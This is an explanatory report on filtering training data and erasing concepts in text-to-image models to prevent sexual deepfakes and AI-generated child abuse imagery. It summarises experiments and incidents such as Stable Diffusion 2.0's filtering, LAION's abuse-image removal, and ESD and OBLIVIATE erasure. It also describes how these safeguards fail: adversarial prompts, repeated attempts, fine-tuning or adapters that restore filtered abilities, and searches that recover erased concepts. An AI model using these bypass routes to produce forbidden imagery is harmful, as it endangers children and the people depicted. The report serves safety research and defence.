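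To check the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit content, though OpenAI gave no figure for the difference. It also drew almost only men when asked for "a ceo", while the unfiltered copy drew some women. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifier might be biased.

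OpenAI corrected for this by giving more weight to the kinds of images that the filter had made rarer. Another classifier estimated the probability p that an image came from the unfiltered dataset, and the image counted p/(1 − p) times in training. An image with p = 0.8 counted four times. This brought both words to within 1% of their original frequency. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes extending the same filters to the next model.

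Stability AI went from almost no filtering to very strict filtering within a few months. In November 2022 it released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it trained on part of LAION-5B, the web collection behind the first version. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the collection, also supplied a classifier that estimates the probability, called p_unsafe, that an image is sexual or otherwise unsuitable. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company used a threshold of 0.1, so it deleted even images that were probably fine by the classifier's estimate. The card warns that the model may not draw faces and people properly.

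In Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.1 followed within weeks. According to Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a catalogue page for the model, Stability AI ran the last 155,000 training steps with a threshold of 0.98, which deletes only images that the classifier is almost certain about. LAION later tried two thresholds in between:

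| Dataset | Deletes images scoring above | Reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 (2022) | 0.1 | Far fewer people in the data |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, last stage (2022) | 0.98 | Fewer harmless images lost |
| Re-LAION-5B research (2024) | 0.95, if the text also contains suspicious keywords | 1.1% of LAION-5B deleted |
| Re-LAION-5B research-safe (2024) | 0.45 | 3.0% of LAION-5B deleted |

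Many users hated version 2.0. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports accusations of censorship and a plan by a group called Unstable Diffusion to raise money for unrestricted models. One user quoted by Creative Bloq complained that the filter had reacted to "every other classical painting". Some of the anger was about the model becoming worse at imitating celebrities and named artists, which Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, attributes to the way the new version encoded text, not to the filter.

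Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, defended the filter by arguing that an open model cannot safely contain both children and sexual content, so one had to be removed. He also pointed out that users could fine-tune sexual content back in. Even without fine-tuning, the filtered model kept some of the ability. An article reproduced in the AI Incident Database reports that David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found some capability for explicit imagery in other versions of Stable Diffusion, with version 1.5 the most problematic. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) quotes a Stanford report that the older, unfiltered 1.5 was still "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery" a year after the release of 2.0.

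In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B with hash matching, looked for images similar to the matches, and ran classifiers. Thiel found more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew its datasets in December 2023. In August 2024, LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, having used lists from child protection organisations to remove 2,236 links. It estimated that more than half of these links were already dead.

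LAION reported that its classifier scored the overwhelming majority of the matched abuse images above 0.99, so even a lenient threshold would have removed most of them, along with a great deal of adult pornography. LAION still concluded that filters alone cannot guarantee a dataset free of abuse images and advised developers to use hash matching as well. Sparing victims from having their abuse used as training material is reason enough to remove the images, but a model trained without them can still be capable of making AI CSAM through composition.

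### Varying the share of unsafe images

The history can't show how much filtering helps, because developers changed datasets, text encoders and thresholds at the same time. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a text-to-image model with 1.2 billion weights, varying the size of the dataset and its share of unsafe images while holding almost everything else fixed.

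Their main dataset contained 7.94 million images from other image generators. LlavaGuard, a model that classifies images by safety, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%. The researchers deleted these images for one model and duplicated them for others until unsafe images made up 5% or 9.6% of the data. They also trained on smaller datasets of 1 million and 100,000 images. Each model then generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts meant to elicit unsafe content. Four classifiers classified these images, and the headline figures come from LlavaGuard.

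| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe outputs, but the effect levelled off. Raising the unsafe share of the training data from 1.2% to 5% increased unsafe outputs by 4.9 points, while raising it further to 9.6% added less than one point. Cutting the share from 9.6% to 1.2% therefore reduces unsafe outputs by 5.8 points, and removing the last 1.2% reduces them by another four. Partial filtering misses much of the possible benefit, which supports OpenAI's preference for a strict threshold.

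Nearly all of the difference came from adversarial prompts. The unsafe output rate on those prompts rose from 18.3% for the cleanest model to 29.2% for the most contaminated. On harmless prompts it stayed around 1% for every model, with no trend. A developer who tests only ordinary requests would therefore see no benefit from filtering.

The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to an unsafe output rate of 20.6% in a dataset of 8 million images and 26.2% in a dataset of 1 million. Repetition might have caused this difference, because every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images each. The model with the smaller dataset therefore trained on each image about 26 times, and the model with the larger one about three times. To check, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model with 0.6% unsafe data for twice as long. Its unsafe output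 rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, while doubling the unsafe share without extra training added 1.6 points. This is decent evidence that proportion caused the difference, although it rests on one training run.

A filter that removes a given fraction of the unsafe images should work about as well on 8 million images as on 1 million. It is unknown whether this holds for billions. The model trained on only 100,000 images did worse than expected from the share of unsafe images in its data, perhaps because that data was much less varied.

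Training also involves chance, since each run starts from different random numbers. Over five runs each, the model trained without unsafe data averaged 17.7% and the model trained with 1.2% unsafe data averaged 21.8%. Every clean run had a lower average than every contaminated one, so the effect looks real. However, the first row and first column of the published table contain identical figures for both models, which is very unlikely if they are separate measurements. The averages may shift a little if this is an error.

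### Why a floor remained

The model trained without any flagged images still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. Because LlavaGuard might have missed some unsafe images, the researchers then removed every image that any of the four classifiers flagged, another 14.7% of the data, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. Just 1% of the images that LlavaGuard passed were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers. That seems far too few to explain the remaining unsafe outputs, even though small amounts of unsafe data have large effects.

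Using AI-made training pictures does not seem to explain the floor, because a model trained on 1.49 million real web photographs, filtered with LlavaGuard, did worse, at 23.1%. That is a concern for companies that train on web photographs. But the researchers did not train a matching model on unfiltered photographs, so the result gives little indication of how much filtering would help such a company.

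The text encoder accounts for part of the floor. It learned what words mean from its own training data, which the image filter never touched, so it can still pass on a detailed representation of a request for nudity. The researchers replaced the original encoder with CLIP, a widely used alternative, and with SafeCLIP, a version that other researchers had retrained to lose unsafe concepts:

| Text encoder | Filtered data | Unfiltered data (1.2% unsafe) |
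| --- | --- | --- |
| T5-Gemma (original) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Using SafeCLIP without filtering reduced unsafe outputs more than filtering the training data and keeping the original encoder, and combining the two measures cut the unsafe output rate by more than half. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) presents a newer encoder that, when paired with Stable Diffusion 1.4, reduces unsafe images about as well as SafeCLIP and gives slightly better results on harmless prompts. Friedrich and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute. They calculated the average difference between the encoder's representations of unsafe and safe prompts and subtracted it during generation, but the unsafe output rate did not fall.

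They conclude that the image network itself produces much of the unsafe content by combining what it learned from harmless pictures. A network trained on pictures of swimwear, bare backs and marble statues has most of the information it needs to approximate a nude. The explanation is plausible, but they reached it by ruling out others and did not trace any unsafe output back to the pictures that made it possible.

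Classifier errors may also account for some of the floor. The cleanest model's rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers. One was the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion, which Schramowski (2023) had avoided in *Safe Latent Diffusion* because of its high false positive rate. Harmless prompts triggered LlavaGuard only about 1% of the time, but an image of someone in underwear, produced by a request for a nude, is much harder to classify. The filtered model was safer than the unfiltered one according to all four classifiers, so the benefit of filtering is better established than the exact floor.

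Repeating a prompt also raises the chance of getting an unsafe image. The researchers ran 256 prompts 16 times each on the cleanest model. About 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 40% did on some attempts, and 2% did every time. A single attempt produced an unsafe image about 16% of the time, but more than 40% of the prompts produced one at least once in 16 attempts.

### Image quality and later training

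Filtering did not noticeably reduce image quality. The usual measure, FID, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The filtered model scored 28.1 and the unfiltered one 27.9. The two models also scored nearly the same on how well images matched their prompts and how much people would probably like them.

LlavaGuard's filter was much less strict than the one used for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. LlavaGuard deleted 1.2% of the pictures, while Stability AI's threshold removed a noticeable share of all the people. The quality scores also came from captions of everyday scenes, so they would not show whether a model had become worse at figure drawing or medical illustration. They don't cover the model with the four-classifier filter either, where a loss of quality would be more likely.

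The benefit of filtering shrank when training continued. Developers usually fine-tune a model on attractive pictures before releasing it, so the researchers did the same with about 3,100 images that all four classifiers had labeled safe. The unsafe output rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model trained on the cleanest data and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the model whose training data was 1.2% unsafe, narrowing the gap from 4 percentage points to 1.3.

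The new pictures did not teach the models unsafe content. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their images more realistic, so attempts at unsafe content that had previously failed now succeeded. If they are right, some of a filtered model's apparent safety comes from generating images poorly, and that part will fade as the model improves. After a shorter round of fine-tuning, the unsafe rate of the filtered model with SafeCLIP, the safer text encoder, also rose by about nine points, but it ended at 18.6%, against 24.5% with the original encoder.

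The same explanation may apply to newer models in general. The researchers gave their prompts to 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the unsafe output rate rose by about six percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm increased most steeply, while nudity stayed flat. This could be because developers filtered sexual images and paid less attention to other unsafe content, but this is a guess, since most of their datasets are not public. Seventeen models is also a small sample, and they differ in much more than their release dates.

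### What the results mean for deepfakes

"Unsafe" in this experiment covers nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or drugs, self-harm, animal cruelty and disasters. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images. The headline rates are a poor guide to sexual deepfakes because most of these categories are unrelated to them.

Sexual content and nudity together made up 5.1% of all outputs from the cleanest model, 7.7% when 1.2% of the training data was unsafe, and 9.0% when 9.6% was. These categories responded most consistently to the share of unsafe training data, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship to it. This makes sense because a model needs training images of something like a nude body to draw one well, whereas whether a scene is humiliating depends on context. Filtering is therefore better suited to nudity than to most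 other harms.

Even so, the cleanest model often produced something unsafe when asked for nudity. Shortly before its training ended, the researchers examined a random 4,000 of their prompts. About 400 of these would have been on nudity, and 154 of those, or nearly four in ten, led to an unsafe image. If every nudity prompt were equally likely to succeed, someone would need seven attempts to be 95% sure of getting an unsafe image, or about 35 seconds at five seconds an image. A provider relying on filtering alone could probably not claim to "reliably prevent" forbidden outputs, as the European ban requires.

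That estimate does not directly measure a model's ability to produce deepfakes. A classifier may flag a blurry or partly covered figure that would be useless to an abuser, and none of the tests measured whether an image resembled a real person. The researchers stress that they neither trained nor tested on illegal material and that their categories are not legal ones. They also studied only models that generate images from text alone. An image editor starts with a photograph and has to generate only the body, which could make the task easier for a filtered model or reveal how little it has learned about bodies. Testing this would require training the same editor on filtered and unfiltered data and comparing the results on photographs of consenting adults.

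## Filtering out one ingredient of a forbidden image

Deleting every forbidden image from a training set is not enough, because a model can combine concepts it learned from separate images. Thorn therefore advises developers to keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content. In December 2025, Creţu and colleagues tested one version of this advice by filtering images of children out of the training data. They used a harmless image as a stand-in for the forbidden one, and the filtered models still produced it within a dozen attempts.

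### Which ingredient to remove

Removing one ingredient makes sense if a model needs both. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that a model's ability to combine concepts depends on the product of its abilities with each one, and emerges once it has reliably learned each one. If a model draws each of two concepts correctly 80% of the time, it would combine them correctly about 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If filtering cut one of those abilities to 5%, the combination would work only 4% of the time, even though the other ability was untouched.

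These numbers are invented. Mai and colleagues point out that research on composition has not focused on abuse imagery. That research has also mostly been on single models. In practice, one ability may be in the base model and the other in an adapter, so neither file could make the image alone.

A developer who accepts the reasoning has three candidates for removal:

| Remove | What a perfect filter would protect against, if nobody altered the model | Main cost |
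| --- | --- | --- |
| All people | AI CSAM and sexual deepfakes of adults | No portraits, crowds, fashion or sport |
| Children | AI CSAM only | No family or school scenes, and damage to related subjects |
| Sexual content | AI CSAM and sexual deepfakes of adults | Fewer nudes in art and medicine, and a category that is hard to define |

Thorn leaves developers to choose between the last two, except for models that make people look younger, which should never train on adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove depictions of children because "a person under 18" is a narrower and clearer category than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition covers paintings, sculptures and partly visible bodies as well as photographs, since a model can learn from all of them.

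### A model without people

OpenAI tried the most drastic option. *GLIDE* (2021), by Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, describes removing images of people from a dataset of several hundred million before training a small version of the model for release. The team labelled several thousand images, trained a classifier on them and set it to miss fewer than 1% of the images with people. An early version missed people in poor light or behind obstructions, and a more accurate one fixed the failures the team had noticed.

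When they checked the classifier on another 1,024 images, they found nobody it had missed. Even so, people could appear in up to about 0.3% of the images that passed, which could be hundreds of thousands of pictures in a dataset of that size. Any such images were too few or too obscure to matter much, because testers using adversarial prompts never got the model to produce a recognisable human.

Besides failing to draw people, the filtered model drew an orange triangle and a recycling symbol less faithfully than an unfiltered model of the same size, probably because it had fewer images to learn from. It could still edit existing pictures, which *GLIDE* flags as a possible route to misuse. When the researchers paired it with a model trained on unfiltered data that could steer the image towards the text, the pair produced some face-like shapes. The steering model did at least as well with another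 public image generator, so the filtered model seems to have contributed little.

GLIDE shows that removing a broad category can be effective against people who only type requests. But Creţu and colleagues observe that a model unable to draw people is far less general than any existing commercial or open model. They asked whether a narrower filter would be enough.

### Finding every child

To remove images of children from a dataset, a developer has to find them. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 detectors. Some estimated ages from faces or bodies, some used a model that answers questions about images, some read only the caption, and some combined image and caption. The main test used about 10,000 images of people from CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images. Human annotators had found a child in 1,675 of them.

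| Best detector using | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

Gaining the last six points of detection meant wrongly flagging many more images. The combined detector flagged an image if either the picture or the caption suggested a child, and it searched captions for a long list of words, even inside other words. A caption with the word "celebration" counted as a match because it contains "brat".

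The 35.0% applies only to images with people in them, so it overstates the loss for a whole dataset. The filter deleted 27.2% of all 2.27 million CC3M images, or about 617,000. The labelled sample suggests that about 151,000 of those showed a child, so about three in four deletions were unnecessary. About 9,800 images of children remained.

The same detector would leave far more in a commercial dataset. Take 2.3 billion images, 7% of them showing children, as in CC3M:

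2.3 billion × 0.07 = 161 million images of children

161 million × (1 − 0.939) ≈ 9.8 million images missed

Even a detector that found 99% of them would miss 1.6 million.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than accuracy, at least for large companies. The researchers also filtered LAION-Face, a collection of 34.3 million web pictures with faces, in nine days on eight data-centre graphics processors. At that speed, about 540 such processors could label 2.3 billion images in the same time. A more accurate detector existed, but it depended on commercial services and would have needed an estimated 11,920 days to label LAION-Face. The detector they used found 87.3% of the child images in the collection and missed about 519,000.

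### Twelve attempts

For each dataset, Creţu and colleagues trained one model from scratch on all the images and another on the filtered images, keeping everything else as similar as they could. They could not legally or ethically test for AI CSAM, so they chose a child wearing glasses as the forbidden image. The filter removed images of children but left many of adults in glasses. To produce the forbidden image, a filtered model therefore had to combine what it had learned about glasses with whatever it had still learned about children.

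The researchers recruited 1,135 people online to rate the images, with at least three people rating each one. An attempt counted as a success if a rater was at least slightly confident that the image showed a child wearing glasses. The researchers used the success rate to calculate how many attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success, which is the measure in their security game.

| Model | Attempts needed (CC3M / LAION-Face) | Average apparent age of the child (CC3M / LAION-Face) |
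| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | Baseline | 7.6 / 7.4 |
| Filtered | 12 / 9 | 15.0 / 15.4 |
| Filtered, more determined attacker | 9 / 7 | 14.6 / 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned on images of children | One more than baseline / same as baseline | 11.3 / 9.9 |

If an attacker needs 12 attempts, between a fifth and a quarter of attempts succeed. At five seconds an image, 12 attempts take a minute. A limit on suspicious requests would have to be very tight to stop the attacker in that time, so the filter by itself gives a closed model little protection.

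The filter did lower raters' confidence that they were looking at a child in glasses, by more than two points on a seven-point scale. The children also looked at least six years older, after allowing for differences in style and image quality, probably because older teenagers resemble the adults who remained in the training data. Someone who looks 15 is still legally a child, so this doesn't make the filter adequate. But pictures of a 17-year-old and a seven-year-old count equally as successes in the attempt count, so it probably understates how much harder it became to generate images of young children.

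Fine-tuning removed most of this protection. The number of attempts needed fell to the baseline or one above it, and an age difference of about three years remained. For an open-weight model, the filter therefore delays misuse by roughly the time fine-tuning takes, which is less than an hour.

A better detector might not change that. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers tried to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that first appeared after the model was trained. About a hundred attempts using different descriptions failed. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The Spanish word for "kitten" inside the name might have helped, so the researchers repeated the test with a scrambled name and still got 85.

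Learning one cartoon character is a much smaller task than learning the whole category of children, and a single researcher judged those images. Still, the result fits what hobbyists do every day with adapters. Perfect filtering might protect a closed model against typed requests, but it would not protect an open-weight model for long.

### Playgrounds and mothers

Children appear in images with other subjects, so deleting those images also deletes some of what a model could have learned about the other subjects. Creţu and colleagues asked each model for 50 images of a playground, a woman and a mother.

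The filtered LAION-Face model became much worse at generating playgrounds. Raters' confidence that its images showed one fell by 2.3 points on the seven-point scale. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in a playground usually belong to children, so the filter had probably removed most of the playgrounds. The filtered CC3M model showed no significant loss. More than half of CC3M's images contain no people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds presumably remained after filtering.

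Women were as easy to generate as before, and their apparent age did not change significantly, but the filtered LAION-Face model was more likely to produce paintings or drawings of them than photographs. Mothers looked about 12 years older in the filtered CC3M model and nine years older in the filtered LAION-Face model. The CC3M model became better at producing a recognisable mother, perhaps because there were fewer children in the pictures to interfere.

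To try to fix these problems, the researchers trained more models using a detector with fewer false alarms. This fixed the ageing mothers and the painted women on LAION-Face, but caused new problems on CC3M, with fewer recognisable playgrounds and more stylised mothers. With only 50 images per subject and this many comparisons, some of the differences may be due to chance, though the playground result on LAION-Face is too large to dismiss as chance.

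An overall quality score would not have shown most of this. The researchers also compared generated and real images statistically across four datasets, and the filter made a significant difference in only two cases. A developer who filters out images of children should therefore test related subjects one by one. A larger dataset would leave more images of playgrounds, but the remaining images of mothers might still be unrepresentative.

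### How far the results carry

These models are small and were trained on millions of images, whereas commercial developers use billions. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be even less effective at that scale, because more child images would slip through and larger models generalise better. They point to the fall from 12 attempts on CC3M to nine on LAION-Face, which is about 15 times larger.

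That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the filter also worked less well on LAION-Face, where children remained in about 2.1% of the images, against 0.6% in CC3M. The experiments by Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the share of unwanted images matters more than their number. If that holds at scale, 9.8 million missed images in a dataset of 2.3 billion would do about as much damage as the 9,800 in CC3M. Larger models do combine concepts better, so the prediction may still be right, but this evidence is not enough to settle it.

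The glasses are a bigger worry because they change only a small part of a picture. The test also covered only images with faces, nearly all of clothed people. A real forbidden image requires a more complicated combination and could take more attempts. Mai and colleagues add that a model may represent abuse material differently from any lawful substitute, and that offenders may alter models in ways the researchers did not imitate. The figure of 12 is best read as evidence that a filtered model can still combine concepts easily, but it is a poor estimate of how long an abuser would need.

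The experiment also removed only one ingredient. The models kept their full ability to generate glasses, just as a model that follows this version of the advice would keep its ability to generate adult sexual content. A developer could filter both ingredients. If each filter alone cut the success rate to a tenth, and the effects multiplied, the two together would cut it to a hundredth. A user with the weights would then have to restore two abilities instead of one, although fine-tuning might restore them together. The experiment did not test this combination, or a child filter combined with the request and output checks that a closed service would also have.

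### The case for separating them anyway

The best reply to these results is that a barrier can be worth having even if a determined person can get past it. Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can always teach a filtered model to make sexual content. But they argue that someone has to do the fine-tuning, and many people who make sexual deepfakes are minors with little technical skill.

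They support this with counts from Civitai. It hosted 37,075 models tagged as sexual that people had built on Stable Diffusion 1.x, and 19,015 built on SDXL, a 2023 successor whose training data seems to have included sexual content again. It hosted only 186 built on the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.x. Anyone could have fine-tuned 2.x to restore its ability to generate sexual images, but hardly anyone shared a model that did.

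Much of that gap arose because people disliked 2.x for everything. Kamachee and colleagues also give the ratio of sexual to other models, which was 0.49 for 1.x and 0.20 for 2.x. Those ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual models built on 1.x and only about 930 built on 2.x. The number of non-sexual models therefore fell by a factor of about 80, while the number of sexual models fell by a factor of about 200. The filter may have contributed to the general unpopularity of 2.x, but so did the new text encoder, and users who wanted sexual content could still use 1.x. The fall in the ratio, by about 60%, is a fairer measure of what filtering might have achieved. It is still a correlation, and it concerns the removal of sexual content, not of images of children.

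A stronger claim is that filtered models resist fine-tuning. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites research by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues to argue that careful selection of training data can make models harder to tamper with. That research was on language models, and Creţu and colleagues found very little resistance when they tested image models. Knowledge spread over many technical documents may be harder to put back than the look of a child or a cartoon cat.

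On balance, separation is worth doing as one layer among several, and sexual content looks like the better ingredient to remove. Filtering it is messier than filtering children, and the model retains some ability to produce it, but the developer can keep playgrounds and family photographs in the training data, and adults get some protection too. Thorn grades separation as "significant", meaning game-changing, but the evidence so far doesn't support that grade for filtering out children alone.

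### Can a filter remove an adult's likeness?

A sexual deepfake of an adult combines two ingredients, a nude body and a particular person's likeness. A developer could try to remove likenesses by deleting pictures of famous people, or by deleting their names from the captions. This would give celebrities some protection from a model that works from text alone.

Filtering out celebrities' likenesses would do almost nothing to protect other people. Mai and colleagues cite a study of AI nudification on the forum 4chan in which people who were not celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. A model usually can't depict a private person until the abuser supplies the likeness with an uploaded photograph or an adapter, so there is usually nothing to filter out beforehand.

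The closest experimental evidence comes from another part of the work by Creţu and colleagues. They adapted their models to three child actors who became famous only after the training datasets were collected. Beforehand, none of the models could generate these actors by name, so each model was in effect perfectly filtered for their likeness. After the adaptation, the actors were about as recognisable in images from the filtered models as in images from the unfiltered ones. Five members of the research team rated the images, because they thought it wrong to show strangers pictures of identifiable children. They rated only 120 images, so they could have missed a modest difference.

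Filtering out likenesses therefore fails for a more basic reason than filtering out children does. A better detector might find the 6% of child images that were missed, but filtering can't remove a photograph that reaches the model only after its release. Unless developers remove all images of people, nude bodies are the only ingredient of these deepfakes that they can usefully filter out.

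## Removing a concept from the model and keeping it removed

A developer who wants an image model that can't draw nude bodies often already has a trained model that can. Retraining from scratch on filtered data takes a lot of computing time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) puts the training time for Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 GPU-hours. Concept erasure instead edits the trained model, which takes a tiny fraction of that time. It now works fairly well against people who only enter prompts, but much less well against people who have the model's weights, because a little more training usually brings the concept back.

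### Training a model against its own prediction

The method that Gandikota and colleagues devised, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept and no new pictures. It makes use of a step in ordinary image generation. Each time the program estimates the noise in a picture, it can run the network twice, once with the prompt and once without. The difference between the two estimates is the prompt's contribution. Generators normally exaggerate that difference to make the picture fit the prompt better, and ESD trains the model to reverse it for one concept:

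1. The program makes two copies of the model, freezes one and edits the other.
2. The edited copy starts a picture from the prompt c, here the word "nudity", and stops partway, leaving a noisy image xₜ.
3. The frozen copy estimates the noise in xₜ with the prompt and again without it.
4. The program combines the two estimates into a target.
5. It adjusts the edited copy so that its own estimate for "nudity" moves closer to the target.

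The target is

ε*(xₜ, t) − η · [ε*(xₜ, t, c) − ε*(xₜ, t)],

where ε* is the frozen copy's estimate and η sets the strength. Suppose that, for one of the thousands of numbers in the compressed image, the frozen copy estimates 0.5 without the prompt and 0.7 with it. The word "nudity" adds 0.2, so with η = 1 the target is 0.3, as far below the neutral estimate as the old one was above it. After 1,000 rounds, asking for nudity pushes the picture away from nudity.

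In terms of probability, the edited model should follow

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η,

where P_old(c | x) is the probability, according to the original model, that image x shows the concept. With η = 1, an image with a probability of 0.9 becomes nine times rarer relative to one with a probability of 0.1. Even a perfect result would therefore make nudes rare, not impossible.

Which weights to edit depends on the concept. Cross-attention layers connect the words of the prompt to parts of the picture. Editing only these layers suits an artist's style, which should disappear only when somebody asks for it. Nudity often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so Gandikota and colleagues edited the other layers to remove it.

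On 4,703 prompts from a public collection that tends to produce inappropriate images, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and the version with the concept erased produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on heavily filtered data, produced 417. Erasure did better than filtering here, although 2.0 differed from 1.4 in other ways.

Stronger erasure removed more nudity but damaged more of the rest:

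| Strength η | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Some concepts were only partly erased. After the researchers erased churches, a classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the images that should have shown one, down from 74%. The model often left out the crosses but kept the building. Erasing French horns worked almost perfectly, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy on nine other object classes from 76% to 49%.

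Gandikota and colleagues were too optimistic when they concluded that users couldn't get around erasure even with access to a model's weights, and that the weights were therefore safe to distribute. ESD remains useful as a baseline, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) compares against it on a newer type of image model.

### Erasing nudity from newer models

Later methods remove much more. In *ActErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran the same 4,703 prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.5. A detector found 665 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 123 after ESD, nine after a 2025 method called STEREO and six after their own method. These totals include armpits, bellies and feet. If we count only genitals, buttocks and female breasts, which the European recitals treat as intimate, the totals are 347, 34, five and three.

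The last figure applies only while ActErase is running, which is a problem for open-weight models. ActErase replaces some of the network's internal signals during image generation but leaves the weights unchanged. This makes it a deployment safeguard, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. STEREO does change the weights, but it worsened image quality, raising the FID error score (lower is better) from 17.0 for the original model to 26.0.

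Most of these methods were developed for models that remove noise from a whole picture at once. Autoregressive models instead build a picture as a sequence of tokens, small visual pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and predict each token from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts words. Their appeal is that one network can handle both text and pictures. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe et al., 2026) adapts ESD to autoregressive models.

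In their method, a frozen copy of the model generates a complete picture from the unwanted prompt. At every position in the sequence, the program compares the frozen copy's predictions for the next token with and without the prompt, lowers the probability of the tokens that the prompt favours, and trains the edited copy to match the new probabilities. Both predictions have to continue the same unfinished picture. An earlier method compared predictions from two separately generated pictures, so the difference also reflected everything else that the pictures didn't share. It raised FID on Janus-Pro from 12.4 to 31.6.

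Shakibania and colleagues tested three models. Each cell shows the result before and after erasure, and the percentages are the share of images in which a detector found nudity:

| Model | Human-checked risky prompts | Prompts from real users | Adversarial set Ring-A-Bell | Adversarial set MMA-Diffusion | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liquid | 45.8% → 3.7% | 17.8% → 5.3% | 91.6% → 3.2% | 20.3% → 2.8% | 14.2 → 15.4 |
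| Emu3-Gen | 45.9% → 5.0% | 7.7% → 1.2% | 82.1% → 11.6% | 23.8% → 1.3% | 12.1 → 15.3 |
| Janus-Pro | 62.1% → 18.1% | 14.4% → 5.2% | 55.8% → 1.1% | 18.7% → 1.0% | 12.4 → 12.3 |

These are large reductions for a modest loss of quality. The Ring-A-Bell results are the most impressive but probably also the least precise. Their rates are all multiples of 1/95, so the test apparently had only 95 prompts, and the 3.2% for Liquid would be three images. The weakest result is Janus-Pro's 18.1% on the human-checked prompts. If every attempt had that chance of producing a nude image, 15 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one.

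Shakibania and colleagues also used adversarial prompts that were fixed in advance. They leave for later work the question of whether the erasure survives someone who adapts their prompts to the erased model, as a persistent abuser would.

Some concepts are easier to erase than nudity, and others are harder. The same method cut the detection of Coca-Cola branding from 88% or more to about 5% or less on all three models, presumably because a logo is a small, distinctive pattern. Gore was much harder to erase. Detection fell from 88% to 39% on Liquid, and only from 95% to 78% on Janus-Pro. The method also became less effective as it erased more things at once. In a preliminary test on Janus-Pro, it completely removed one or two kinds of object, but with three, four and five kinds the average detection rate rose to 12%, 25% and 48%. A company that forbids many kinds of content can't assume that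 a good result for nudity will hold for the other kinds, or when all of them are erased together.

A low detection rate can also make a method look more effective than it is. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that standard classifiers often rate meaningless noise as safe, so a model that has broken down can get an excellent nudity score. Noise doesn't harm the person an abuser wanted to depict, but a developer who needs a working product will probably not release that model, and its score is little evidence of how safe the released model is.

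### Gone, or only harder to reach

When an erased model draws a clothed person in response to a request for a nude, it may have lost the ability to draw nudes, or the request may just no longer lead there. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call these removal and avoidance. To tell them apart, they erased ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. They then searched for inputs that would bring each concept back. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept in five of the cases:

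| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, after a search | Unrelated concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE (calculates new weights directly) | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
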